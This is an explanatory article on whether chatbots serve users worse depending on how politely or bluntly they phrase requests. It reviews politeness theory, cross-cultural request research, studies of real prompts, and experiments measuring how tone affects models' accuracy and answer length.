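# Do chatbots serve some users worse because of how they speak? Politeness, communication style and fairness

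## What would it mean for a chatbot to serve blunt users worse than polite ones?

People ask chatbots for things in the ways they learned to ask other people. Some write full, courteous sentences and thank the program afterwards, while others type two words. Communication style means how a person words a request (its directness, formality, politeness and length), not what they ask for. Researchers in linguistics and computer science have begun to test whether style changes chatbots' answers. They treat this partly as a matter of fairness, because style varies with language, region, age, class and sex. A chatbot that gave better answers to some styles than to others could serve whole groups worse without any information about who they are.

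A cook making duck à l'orange with a chatbot's help might type "Next step", "Can you show me the next step, please?" or "I'm ready for the next step". Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, found all three kinds of wording in the messages that people sent during a cooking experiment. In each case the cook needs the same instruction, to score the skin of the duck and season it with salt.

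A more workable standard than identical replies is that all users get what they need to do the task, for about the same effort, however they ask. Someone who types two words may be in a hurry and glad of a short answer. But if a chatbot tells only the polite cook how deep to score the fat on a piece of meat, a blunt beginner may cut through into the meat, though an experienced cook would lose nothing. The standard is hard to apply because a chatbot can't tell from the words "Next step" whether the user is an expert, a beginner with wet hands, someone with little English or someone who always writes like that. A polite hint such as "I'm ready for the next step" can also be misread, because it is literally a statement about the cook, and a chatbot that replied only "Great!" would leave the cook waiting.

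### Politeness, directness and insult

Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, gave the best-known account of why people soften their requests. They studied Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in the Mexican state of Chiapas, and English in the United States and England, and found that speakers of these unrelated languages build polite phrases in similar ways. They explained this using the concept of face, a person's public self-image. In their theory, everyone wants to be approved of (positive face) and not to be imposed on (negative face). "Positive" and "negative" here don't mean good and bad.

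Much of ordinary talk threatens either negative or positive face. In *Indirectness*, a survey of the field, Ruytenbeek (2024) uses the example of the command "Shut the door", which threatens the hearer's negative face because it limits their freedom to act as they want. Criticism of someone's work damages their positive face instead. A speaker who still has to make a request can choose among several ways to make it.

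| Manner of asking | In the kitchen | Effect on face |
|---|---|---|
| Bald request | "Next step" | States the want and does nothing to soften it |
| Positive politeness | "Great tip, thanks! What's next?" | Shows approval of the hearer |
| Negative politeness | "Can you show me the next step, please?" | Leaves the hearer room to decline |
| Hint | "I'm ready for the next step" | Leaves the request unspoken, so that the hearer may pass over it |

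A speaker can also choose not to ask at all. In the theory, the choice depends on how heavily the request weighs on the hearer. Brown and Levinson wrote that weight as a sum, W = D + P + R, where D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition as their culture judges it. People phrase heavier requests more cautiously. "Pass me the hammer" needs no softening between workmates, but asking an employer for a large loan needs a good deal. The weight is small for a chatbot, because a request doesn't inconvenience the program and the program has no authority over the user. The theory would therefore roughly predict a bare "Next step" even from a well-mannered person.

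Directness needs to be kept apart from politeness. Directness is how openly a request states what the speaker wants, on a scale from commands to hints. In *Indirectness and politeness in requests*, Blum-Kulka (1987) asked native speakers of Hebrew and English to judge requests, and concluded that politeness does not consistently increase with indirectness. A hint spares the hearer an open demand but imposes on them in another way, by making them work out what the speaker wants. Blum-Kulka therefore argued that politeness requires a certain clarity. Later studies surveyed by Ruytenbeek also found that more indirect requests do not reliably strike people as more polite, and that a very elaborate request can sound overdone. Linguists also disagree about the exact order of the scale. The command "Shut the door" is plainly more direct than a remark about the cold, but it is much less clear whether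 "Can you shut the door?" is more or less direct than "I would like you to shut the door".

The linguist Jonathan Culpeper, who has collected competing definitions of impoliteness in Lancaster University's *Definitions of Impoliteness*, traces it to an attack on face that the speaker intends or the hearer perceives. The setting therefore matters as much as the words. Shouting offensive language at an elderly neighbour in a quiet street may cause outrage, while the same shouting in a football crowd may pass without notice. Culpeper's list of impolite strategies, in Lancaster University's *Strategies*, includes bluntness where face is at stake and the withholding of expected politeness, such as not giving thanks for a present. A blunt request can therefore be rude in one setting and ordinary in another. Few people in a kitchen would mind a direct "Next step", though "Next step, you idiot" is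 insulting. An attack can also be indirect, as sarcasm usually is, and "Take your time, it's only burning" is unkind even though it is indirect.

Many experiments blur this distinction by comparing courteous prompts with rude ones, which changes directness, courtesy and hostility all at once. If the answers get worse, the insults may be the whole cause, and the result would then not be evidence about users who merely leave out "please". Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, avoided this problem by writing separate sets of bald prompts, two kinds of polite prompt and two kinds of impolite prompt, with a hundred of each in English, Hindi and Spanish. Elsweiler and colleagues also separated a terse style from an abusive one. They had to construct the abusive style themselves, because none of the 30 people whose conversations they analysed had been abusive. The fairness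 question is mostly about blunt users, since few communities, if any, customarily insult the people they ask for help.

### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot has no face to lose in the theory's sense, so if its answers do change with the user's manner, the reason must lie in how developers build it. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text written mostly by people. That text includes countless exchanges, from polite to rude, in which one person asks and another replies. In instruction training, developers then train the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text. In preference tuning, human raters compare alternative answers and say which they prefer. Developers commonly use these ratings to train a second program, a reward model, which scores answers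 automatically, and then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. Many also train their models on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming. When a user types a request, the model works from all of its words, including any "please", so two wordings of one request are different inputs and may or may not lead to the same answer.

### Poor service, refusal and insult by machine

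People who study fairness in software classify harms by their effect on people. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a free package for testing fairness, defines quality-of-service harms as those that can occur when a system works less well for one person than for another, even if it withholds no opportunity, resource or information. Microsoft's *Fairness-related harms in AI systems* applies the term to groups and gives speech recognition as an example. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, a 2022 review of computing research, cites a study in which speech recognition systems made about 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers.

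The same review, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), divides the harm into feeling excluded, the extra effort of making the system work, and the loss of its intended benefit. The extra effort is easy to overlook because it can hide the other losses. In a study the review quotes, one user of voice technology said, "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response." A chatbot user who learns to write longer and more courteous requests might get answers as good as anyone's, but only with extra effort. Users who never learn to do this would keep getting worse answers.

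Two related harms, allocation harm and demeaning portrayal, need different evidence. An allocation harm occurs when a system gives or withholds something important, such as a job, a loan or a school place. Demeaning portrayal presents a group as lower in status or less worthy of respect; the review's example is an advertising system that showed the word "arrest" more often beside searches for Black-sounding names. A chatbot that screened loan applicants and rejected the blunt ones would cause an allocation harm, while one that described speakers of a dialect as lazy would demean them. The cook who gets a less detailed explanation of how to score a duck has received poorer service but suffered neither of these harms.

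The line between poor service and allocation harm is less clear than these examples suggest, because chatbots mainly provide information and Fairlearn lists withheld information among allocation harms. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) helps draw that line by describing opportunity as lost when people have unequal access to information they need to take part in society on equal terms. A missing cooking tip falls well short of that, but an answer about housing benefit that leaves out a deadline might qualify, and could then be both poor service and a denied opportunity.

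None of these definitions requires a prejudiced designer or a system that knows who its user is. Fairlearn defines unfairness by its impact on people, not by its causes or the intentions behind it. Its guide also goes beyond the groups protected by discrimination law, and mentions whether someone is a native speaker of a language as a feature worth checking. Both points apply to style, where any unfairness would be a side effect of wording.

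### Three claims that have to hold together

The claim that chatbots serve some groups worse because of how they speak depends on three others. Groups of users must differ in how they talk to chatbots. A model must give different answers when only the style of a request changes, which is called a style effect. And the difference between those answers must matter to the person who asked. It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of all three.

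If one community asks bluntly and another hedges, neither is worse off as long as a model answers both equally well. It is also unclear how far people carry habits from human conversation over to machines. People in both communities who would never say "Next step" to a waiter may type it to a chatbot, so a difference that linguists have measured between the two could shrink or vanish there.

A style effect without a difference between groups is a weaker kind of unfairness. Some individuals would get worse answers than others, which fits Fairlearn's wording about one person and another, but every group would be affected equally. Even where groups do differ, the effect on them is smaller than the effect on a single request. For example, a model might give useful answers to 90 per cent of polite requests and 80 per cent of blunt ones. If one group words 60 per cent of its requests bluntly and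 another 40 per cent, the blunter group gets a useful answer 84 per cent of the time and the other group 86 per cent. The ten-point difference between styles becomes a two-point gap between groups because both groups use both styles. In general, the gap due to style equals the difference in how often the groups use the weaker style, multiplied by how much that style lowers the rate of useful answers, provided that it lowers the rate equally for both groups and they ask for the same things.

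That last condition often fails in real conversations. A polite user may also be curious, ask where a recipe comes from, and get more information because they asked for more. To isolate style, researchers use matched rewriting, in which they put one question in several styles and compare the answers. A difference between the answers is good evidence that wording affects the model's output, but it does not show that any actual group writes like the researchers' versions. When a study finds a gap between two groups of real users, style may not be the cause, since the groups may also differ in dialect, subject or what they disclose about themselves.

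The claim that researchers can most easily take for granted is that the difference matters to the user, because length and the number of facts are easy to count. Elsweiler and colleagues warn against treating such counts as usefulness, and point out that long answers can penalise people who are short of time or attention. The terse cook who gets one clear sentence may be better off than the polite cook who has to read a paragraph beside a hot pan. In that case, style does affect the answer, but any unfairness is to the polite user.

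Several studies may also each support one part of the fairness charge without proving it together. Suppose that one survey finds that older people in some country prefer to hint at what they want, an experiment in another language finds that insults make a model less accurate, and a third study finds that accuracy matters a great deal to patients who ask about medicines. All three could be sound, but the charge would remain unproved, because nobody has shown that older people insult chatbots or that hints make the answers less accurate. The evidence must show that the style a group uses draws worse answers from a system the group uses, on tasks where worse answers harm its members.

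## Do communities differ in how they make requests, and do they carry this over to chatbots?

The best-known evidence that communities ask for things differently comes from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which linguists in several countries set up in the 1980s to compare requests and apologies across languages. *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (Blum-Kulka, House and Kasper, 1989) reports its main results. University students completed a written exercise, called a discourse completion task, in which they read short descriptions of everyday scenes and filled in a missing line of dialogue. In one scene, a student wants a flatmate to clean up a messy kitchen, and participants wrote what they thought the student would say. Because everyone responds to the same scenes, differences in wording can't come from differences in what people want.

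The researchers sorted the requests into nine categories, from the bare imperative to the mild hint, and grouped these into direct requests, conventionally indirect requests and hints. A conventionally indirect request, such as "Could you clean up the kitchen?", is literally a question about ability or willingness, but listeners hear it as a request. Speakers of Argentinian Spanish were the most direct, followed by speakers of Hebrew. Speakers of Canadian French and German were in the middle, and speakers of Australian English were the least direct. All five groups used conventionally indirect requests most often, so they differed mainly in how often they used the same forms.

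They also differed in how much they softened a request. Australians added more softening words than speakers of Canadian French, Hebrew or Argentinian Spanish. CARLA, a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, gives an example from an earlier report on the project by Blum-Kulka and Olshtain (1984): "I was wondering if you could possibly present your paper next week".

Completion tasks record what people think they would say, without a hearer who reacts as they speak. A community's place in the ranking also depends on which other communities are included. *Request Speech Act of Indonesian English Learners and Australian English Speakers* used the same kind of task and found the Australians more direct than the Indonesians, though the Indonesians were writing in a foreign language and may have relied on formulas learned in class. *Directness vs. indirectness* (Marsily, 2018)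 examined Spanish and French requests from informal and educational settings and found direct forms among the most frequent in both languages. The ranking is therefore not a reliable guide to any fixed national character.

Emails are better evidence of what people do. Murphy and De Felice (2019), in *Routine politeness in American and British English requests*, compared requests in two collections of workplace emails and found that British writers used "please" about twice as often as Americans. The word was more routine for the British writers, so an American who leaves it out may just be following the local norm. But the emails came from different workplaces, so office habits could explain part of the difference.

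Merrison and colleagues (2012), in *Getting stuff done*, studied emails in which students at British and Australian universities asked staff for help. The two groups phrased their requests in broadly similar ways, but British students tended to present themselves as dependent on the institution, and Australian students more as the lecturer's equals. This difference would not show up in a count of imperatives or uses of "please", but it could still affect a chatbot's answer, because a student who explains why they need help supplies facts that a bare request leaves out.

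### Does one theory of politeness fit everyone?

Brown and Levinson's account of face gives researchers a common vocabulary for these differences, but several linguists have objected that it presents Western norms as universal. *Different cultures, different languages, different speech acts* (Wierzbicka, 1985) compares English with Polish. English speakers avoid bare imperatives even in friendly offers and prefer questions, which Wierzbicka attributes to the value English-speaking cultures place on personal autonomy. Polish speakers use imperatives much more freely, and a host who orders a guest to sit down and eat is being warm. If Wierzbicka is right, a scale that treats the imperative as the least polite form measures how far a request departs from English habits.

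Two Japanese linguists went further and questioned the idea of negative face itself. Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, argued that Japanese speakers are concerned less with protecting their own territory than with acknowledging their place among other people. A common phrase on meeting someone literally asks them to treat the speaker well. Brown and Levinson would class this as an imposition, but Japanese speakers hear it as courteous because it acknowledges dependence. Ide (1989), in *Formal forms and discernment*, argued that much Japanese politeness is discernment rather than strategy, meaning that speakers recognise what the situation requires and conform to it. Even someone who remarks that today is Saturday has to choose a plain or polite verb form according to who is listening, although the remark threatens nobody's face.

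Brown and Levinson replied in the 1987 edition of their book that they claimed universality only for the basic wishes behind face, and that cultures differ in what counts as an imposition and whose face matters most. Fukada and Asato (2004) defended the theory's treatment of Japanese in *Universal politeness theory*. They argued that rank and distance matter greatly in Japanese society, so even a harmless remark to a superior has a high total weight in Brown and Levinson's sum and calls for a polite form.

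The defence works, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any pattern will fit if researchers can set the weights for each culture after seeing how people talk. The dispute matters little for a study of chatbots, since both sides accept that communities word their requests differently. The critics' examples matter more when researchers label the requests. A coder who assumes English norms might label an ordinary Polish imperative "blunt" and then report that Polish users are curt. Blum-Kulka also found that the most indirect requests are not reliably the most polite, so coders can't judge politeness by indirectness alone.

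### What people type to chatbots

All this evidence concerns requests to people. Hill, Ford and Farreras (2015), in *Real conversations with artificial intelligence*, compared 100 instant-messaging conversations between people with 100 conversations between people and Cleverbot, a chatbot that predates today's language models. People wrote shorter messages to Cleverbot, used a narrower vocabulary and swore more. Many users treated Cleverbot as a toy, so the comparison is weak evidence about how people ask a chatbot for practical help. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that users wrote more politely and more grammatically to human agents than to chatbots built on language models.

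In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Language models labelled the prompts, and the two linguists checked and corrected the labels. Polite or sociable wording, such as "please" or a word of thanks, appeared in 16.2 per cent of requests and questions in 2023 and 10.9 per cent in 2025. The following breakdown, based on their counts, shows how users asked ChatGPT to do something, excluding questions that only sought information.

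| Form of request | Example | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | "Translate the song." | 49% | 39% |
| Statement | "I need this song translated." | 26% | 29% |
| Question | "Can you translate this song?" | 13% | 8% |
| Fragment | "translate song" | 6% | 13% |
| Pasted material alone | The lyrics, with no instruction | 6% | 11% |

Every group in the completion tasks preferred conventionally indirect requests, such as "Can you translate this song?" ChatGPT users phrased requests this way about one time in eight in 2023 and one time in thirteen in 2025. Brown and Levinson's theory would predict part of this difference, because a request imposes less on a program than on a flatmate. But the difference does suggest that people drop some of their usual manners with chatbots.

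The requests that replaced imperatives and polite questions were mostly shorter. Šekrst and Karlić count fragments and pasted text as indirect, because the user leaves the model to infer the task. By that measure, indirect requests rose from 34.3 to 41.7 per cent of all requests and questions. This kind of indirectness has little to do with courtesy. Users named the action they wanted in 62.9 per cent of task requests in 2023 and 48.0 per cent in 2025. The fall was almost as large in opening messages, where no earlier exchange could show what the user wanted. Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have come to rely on ChatGPT to work out what they mean.

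But individual users may not have changed their habits. Far more people used ChatGPT in 2025 than in 2023, and the newcomers may have been terser from the start. People may also choose to share conversations that went unusually well. Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite pattern on the same measures in a preliminary sample of prompts associated with r/ChatGPT, a forum where enthusiasts trade advice on prompting. If that holds up in a larger sample, users' styles may differ as much because of practice and advice as because of upbringing.

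Politeness also changes within a conversation. Mehta and colleagues describe a controlled experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues, with 1,684 participants, in which politeness towards AI declined over a session. But *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), which analysed real chats, found that users said "please" much more often after their first message and then less often again, and that their thanks usually came in the last message. Between people, "please" normally comes with the first request. Chatbot users may say it later because they begin as if operating a machine and fall into conversational habits once it answers like a person.

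Politeness may also depend on whether people speak or type. Mehta and colleagues mention a study by Hu and colleagues in which 25 people used more polite wording when they spoke to ChatGPT than when they typed. The sample is small, but the finding is a reason not to assume that typed prompts represent how someone talks to a voice assistant.

### Do groups of users differ?

If all groups became briefer with chatbots, that would not make service unequal. In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) looked for differences between social classes. They surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung social ladder, which the researchers divided into lower, middle and upper groups. Those who used chatbots copied out recent prompts, 6,482 in total.

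Prompts averaged 27.0 words in the lower group, 22.3 in the middle group and 18.4 in the upper group. The difference between the lower and upper groups was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Expressions such as "hello" and "thank you" appeared in 6.34 per cent of the lower group's prompts, 5.08 per cent of the middle group's and 4.29 per cent of the upper group's. These differences were not statistically significant, although Bassignana and colleagues, in their abstract, associate such expressions with lower status. There is therefore much better evidence for a class difference in length than in courtesy.

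If chatbots gave poorer answers to short requests, the upper group would be worse off, contrary to the usual worry about disadvantaged users. Bassignana and colleagues suggest a different danger, that models might work better with abstract or sophisticated language. The upper group's wording was only slightly more abstract, averaging 2.57 on a scale from one (abstract) to five (concrete), against 2.66 for the lower group. The researchers did not test whether any of these differences changed the answers.

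Subject matter could also explain some of the gap in length. Upper-group and middle-group users more often wanted help with writing, coding and data analysis, while lower-group users more often brainstormed, chatted or asked about general knowledge. When asking about money, one lower-group user wanted to know how to reduce debt, and an upper-group user wanted to know how long to invest. Bassignana and colleagues trained a simple program to guess a writer's class from the words of a prompt. It scored 39 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy, while always guessing the most common class would score 25. This indicates that prompts carry some information about class, but the program could have used what people asked about as well as how they asked.

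The sample also has weaknesses. People who take paid online surveys are probably more at ease with technology than most, and some may have made up prompts instead of copying real ones. The researchers expected larger differences in the general population, which is plausible but still a guess.

Surveys cover more kinds of user, but they rely on what people say about themselves. In YouGov figures published by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ, Americans who manage other people were the most likely to use courteous words with AI, at 49 per cent, and those aged 45 to 65 were the least likely, at 19 per cent. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, a survey of 2,000 people, found that the youngest adults, Generation Z, were the most polite. Both results run against the expectation that older people would bring more formal manners to a chatbot. heise online's *Men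 insult AI bots* reported a survey of 1,005 people by Bitkom, a German industry association, in which 9 per cent of men and 3 per cent of women said they had insulted a chatbot.

People seem more polite to chatbots in surveys than in their messages. Nearly half of those in the Talker Research survey said they were polite to AI, but only about one in nine of the 2025 prompts that Šekrst and Karlić collected had any polite or sociable wording. Both figures can be right, since someone who thanks a chatbot once after ten bare requests may well think of themselves as polite. The same person can also be rude. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* describes a survey by Tidio, a company that sells chatbots, in which users switched between courtesy and rudeness, often within one conversation. A survey that classifies people as polite or rude doesn't measure how many of the requests a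 chatbot answers are polite or rude.

### Do people leave their community's norms behind?

There is reason to expect people to keep some of their habits with chatbots. Bassignana and colleagues cite 1990s research by Reeves and Nass, according to which people follow the social scripts they use with each other when a computer gives humanlike cues such as natural language. If so, a fluent chatbot should draw out more of a user's ordinary manners than a search box does. Real prompts rarely include "please", so people don't seem to bring all of their usual courtesy to chatbots, but the idea that they keep a fraction of it fits the evidence well.

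Suppose one community says "please" in half of its requests to people and another in a quarter. If both say it only a fifth as often to chatbots, the rates fall to 10 and 5 per cent. The first community still says "please" twice as often as the second, but the difference has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 5. If leaving out "please" lowered the rate of useful answers by ten percentage points, the gap in useful answers between the communities would be half a point instead of two and a half. The gap could also grow if one community stopped saying "please" to chatbots and the other did not.

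The difference between British and American requests may be smaller with chatbots than with people. Murphy and De Felice found a twofold difference in the use of "please" in emails, but a survey on manners towards AI, described in TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, found little difference between the two countries. According to Tech-X-Treme's *Only around 70% of people are polite to AI* (2025), which reposted the results, 71 per cent of British users said they were always polite, only slightly more than in the United States. However, the survey relied on users' descriptions of their own manners, and Americans may feel polite without using the word "please". A proper test would give people from both countries the same tasks and have some make their requests to a person and others to a chatbot.

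In some languages, users can't simply leave politeness out. A Japanese verb is plain or polite, and a Spanish speaker who addresses someone has to choose between familiar and formal forms. Šekrst and Karlić therefore warn that their method of marking politeness as present or absent would not transfer to such languages. A Japanese user who types a bare noun avoids the choice, but one who writes a whole sentence has to choose a level of formality, and the chatbot has no agreed social rank to guide that choice. Users may thus keep applying norms from human conversation for longer in these languages than in English, where they can just leave out "please".

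Groups of users have differed most visibly in how much they swear. The largest set of figures comes from the analytics company Searchable, which in November 2026 published an analysis of 8 million messages from Americans' chats with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reported that men used 33 per cent more derogatory language than women, although such words made up only 19.1 of every 10,000 that users wrote or said. According to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), 31 per cent of complaints with profanity were settled by the end of the conversation, against 41 per cent of calm corrections. The study is the company's own, its users volunteered their messages, and it compares different problems as well as different tones. 葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, reported that 52 per cent of the hostile messages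 followed an ignored instruction, a wrong answer or a misunderstanding. People swear most when a problem is already proving hard, so its difficulty could account for both the swearing and the failure to fix it.

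## Does the tone of a question change whether the answer is right?

Unlike records of real conversations, experiments can show whether hostility makes a chatbot's answers worse, because the researchers choose the tone. They put a courteous or hostile sentence in front of a question with a known answer and count how often a model gets it right. Most experiments use multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark without judging how good an explanation is.

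### Two questions out of fifty

The best-known of these experiments, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, October 2025), tested GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to check an earlier finding by Yin and colleagues that impolite prompts often lower accuracy. Dobariya and Kumar used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to generate 50 questions in mathematics, science and history, each with four possible answers. In one, the model has to work out how much money Jake had at first if he gave half to his brother, spent $5 and was left with $10. They put every question to GPT-4o in five tones and told it to reply with a single letter and no explanation. The table gives the percentage of right answers in the original test and in their February 2026 rerun.

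| Tone | Example of the opening sentence | 2025 paper | 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | "Please answer the following question:" | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | None | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | "If you're not completely clueless, answer this:" | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | "Hey gofer, figure this out." | 84.8% | 82.6% |

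In the first test, accuracy rose at every step from the most polite tone to the rudest. But the total rise was four percentage points, or two questions on a 50-question test. Dobariya and Kumar ran the test ten times in each tone and compared the scores. In that comparison, eight of the ten possible pairs of tones differed by more than chance would explain.

All ten runs used the same 50 questions, however, so they show only that GPT-4o did slightly better on those questions when an insult came first. If GPT-4o happened to get two of them right only after certain words, the gap would recur across runs, but it couldn't be used to predict results on other questions.

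Dobariya and Kumar (2026) published the rerun in May, in a longer paper also called *Mind Your Tone*. This time, accuracy did not rise steadily as the tone got ruder. The very rude tone still scored highest, but the very polite one came second, only 0.4 points behind, and questions with no opening sentence scored lowest. Dobariya and Kumar attributed most of the variation to noise. OpenAI may also have altered GPT-4o between the two tests. The original four-point gap was still being reported in November 2026, when Quiroz-Gutierrez led with it in the *Fortune* article *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, while noting that GPT-4o is no longer available to most users.

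### Seven tones and four models

The May paper also describes a much larger test. Dobariya and Kumar gave GPT-4o and three other inexpensive models 570 questions from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions ranging from school level to professional level. They used ten questions from each of its 57 subjects and added two extreme tones. The flattering prompts included "You are the greatest of inventions humans have ever developed", and the threatening ones included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you". The figures are percentages of right answers, averaged over ten runs.

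| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 60.5 |
| Very polite | 81.0 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 |
| Neutral | 81.3 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 70.9 |
| Rude | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.3 | 72.5 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 64.2 |

No tone was best for all four models. GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano did best with no opening sentence, Flash Lite with a polite one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a threatening one. The gap between the best and worst tone was 1.3 points, or seven or eight questions, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more than 11 points for GPT-5-nano and Flash Lite.

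The evidence is strongest for Flash Lite. It gave the same answers in all ten runs, so the repeats added no information, and Dobariya and Kumar had to compare the tones question by question instead. That is a better test because it accounts for the luck of which questions were in the set. Out of 570 questions, Flash Lite got 59 fewer right with flattery than with the neutral prompt, 38 fewer with threats and 22 fewer with insults, all larger drops than chance would explain. It did slightly better with the polite, very polite and mildly rude prompts than with the neutral one, but those differences could easily be luck.

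The small gains for Gemini 2.5 Flash are less certain, because the statistical tests behind them again treat ten runs as ten separate pieces of evidence. Dobariya and Kumar also report that the model's accuracy in some subjects, such as professional law, varied by about 20 points between tones. Each subject had ten questions, so that difference amounts to about two questions, and they call this part of the evidence weak.

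The effect of tone also depends on how hard the questions are for the model. When Dobariya and Kumar gave GPT-5-nano their original 50 questions, it scored at least 99.2 per cent in every tone. Tone can only affect accuracy on questions that a model might get either right or wrong.

### When models reason before they answer

In these tests the models had to reply with only a letter. In a July paper, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) told the same four models to show their reasoning step by step before choosing, again on 570 MMLU questions in seven tones. They also counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer, because companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. In the table below, the spread is the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst tones.

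| Model | Spread, letter only (May) | Spread, with reasoning (July) | Best tone, May and July | Average length by tone (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0 points | 1.2 points | Neutral; rude | 223–291 tokens |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.1 points | 0.8 points | Neutral; very rude | 1,199–1,379 tokens |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 points | 2.5 points | Threatening; neutral | 725–942 tokens |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 points | 3.0 points | Polite; neutral | 1,222–2,195 tokens |

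The two large spreads nearly disappeared. Threats had lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points in May, but in July it scored half a point higher with threats than with a neutral prompt. Reasoning may well make models less sensitive to tone, since a model that works through a problem has a chance to correct a mistake before answering.

However, Kumar and Dobariya also wrote new opening sentences in every tone, removed most of the randomness from three of the models, and switched off the hidden reasoning that the Gemini models can do before they reply. The last change might explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash became more sensitive to tone, if it had been using hidden reasoning in May. A test of the effect of reasoning would have to keep the tones and settings fixed and change only the instruction to reason.

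The ranking of tones also changed between May and July. The neutral prompt went from best to worst for GPT-4o and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so users who chose a tone for either model based on the May results would have chosen badly in July. Asking for reasoning seems to have helped far more than any choice of tone. On neutral prompts, Flash Lite's accuracy rose from 70.9 to 88.3 per cent, a larger gain than the gap between its best and worst tones in May.

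Tone affected the length of the answers more than their accuracy. Kumar and Dobariya report that length varied by 13 to 44 per cent, depending on the model. They calculated these percentages relative to the longest answers, which makes the differences look smaller than if they had used the shortest as the baseline. Flash Lite's answers to polite prompts were 80 per cent longer than its answers to neutral ones. Longer answers cost more for companies that pay by the token, and users wait longer for them.

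The effect of tone on answer length varied by model. GPT-4o fit the pattern Kumar described to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in which rude and threatening language brings shorter answers and politeness and flattery bring longer ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its longest answers to threatening prompts, and Flash Lite's answers were 35 per cent longer for the rude prompt than for the neutral one.

### Rudeness or an order to be brief?

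It isn't clear that tone caused even the differences in length, because the prompts also contained different instructions about how to answer. The rude prompt in the July paper tells the model not to "give any extra text" and to answer immediately, and the very rude one forbids "useless commentary". The neutral prompt asks for "the single letter" of the right option, while the polite one asks the model to evaluate the question "carefully". All four were added to a standing instruction to reason step by step, which some of them contradict.

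The remedy is to write each tone in two versions, one with the order to be brief and one without. In *Does Being Rude to AI Work?* (2026), Jim Bennett of Arize, which sells software for testing AI systems, describes a similar comparison on six models. He reports that much of the apparent saving from rude prompts disappeared once tone and brevity were separated. This comes from a company blog post, so it is more a lead for other researchers than a settled finding, but it is what the wording of the July prompts would suggest.

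The same mixture may explain some of the lost accuracy. Kumar and Dobariya looked closely at Flash Lite, which answered 25 questions correctly after the neutral prompt but wrongly after the rude one. Judging by its overall scores, it did the reverse on about eight questions. A split that uneven would rarely happen by chance between two tones chosen in advance, but these were the best and worst of seven, which makes a large chance difference more likely. In about 20 of the 25 cases, the model chose a plausible wrong option, often by taking a shortcut.

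One of the 25 was about the shape of a thionyl chloride molecule. After the rude prompt, Flash Lite left out a pair of electrons on the sulphur atom and concluded that the molecule was flat. After the neutral prompt, it made the same mistake at first, then rechecked the bonding, added the missing pair and chose the right shape, in an answer three times as long.

Another question asked what angle to aim a cannon on a moving truck to make the ball travel as far as possible. After the rude prompt, Flash Lite gave the textbook angle of 45 degrees, which is right for a stationary cannon. After the neutral prompt, it allowed for the truck's speed and answered 49 degrees, using more than 10,000 tokens. A demand for an immediate answer with no extra text would explain both shortcuts at least as well as the rudeness does. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Flash Lite's answers were longer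 on average after rude prompts than after neutral ones.

A third case shows a weakness in the marking, which penalised the reply that would have served a real user better. The question contained only the words "Cultural homogenization" and options such as "1,2,3", without the numbered statements that the options referred to. After the rude prompt, Flash Lite replied that nobody could determine the answer, and lost the mark. After the neutral prompt, it made up plausible statements, reasoned from them and happened to pick the right option.

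### What other researchers found

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton business school ran a simpler comparison in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They used 198 biology, physics and chemistry questions so hard that people with doctorates in the subject get about a third wrong. They began each question with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question", and asked each version 100 times. They counted how many questions a model got right all 100 times, how many at least 90 times, and how many more than half the time.

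GPT-4o showed no reliable difference between the two wordings on any of these standards. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version, did reliably better with "please", but only on the loosest standard, which it met on about 13 more questions. On that standard GPT-4o did better with the order, though the difference could be due to chance.

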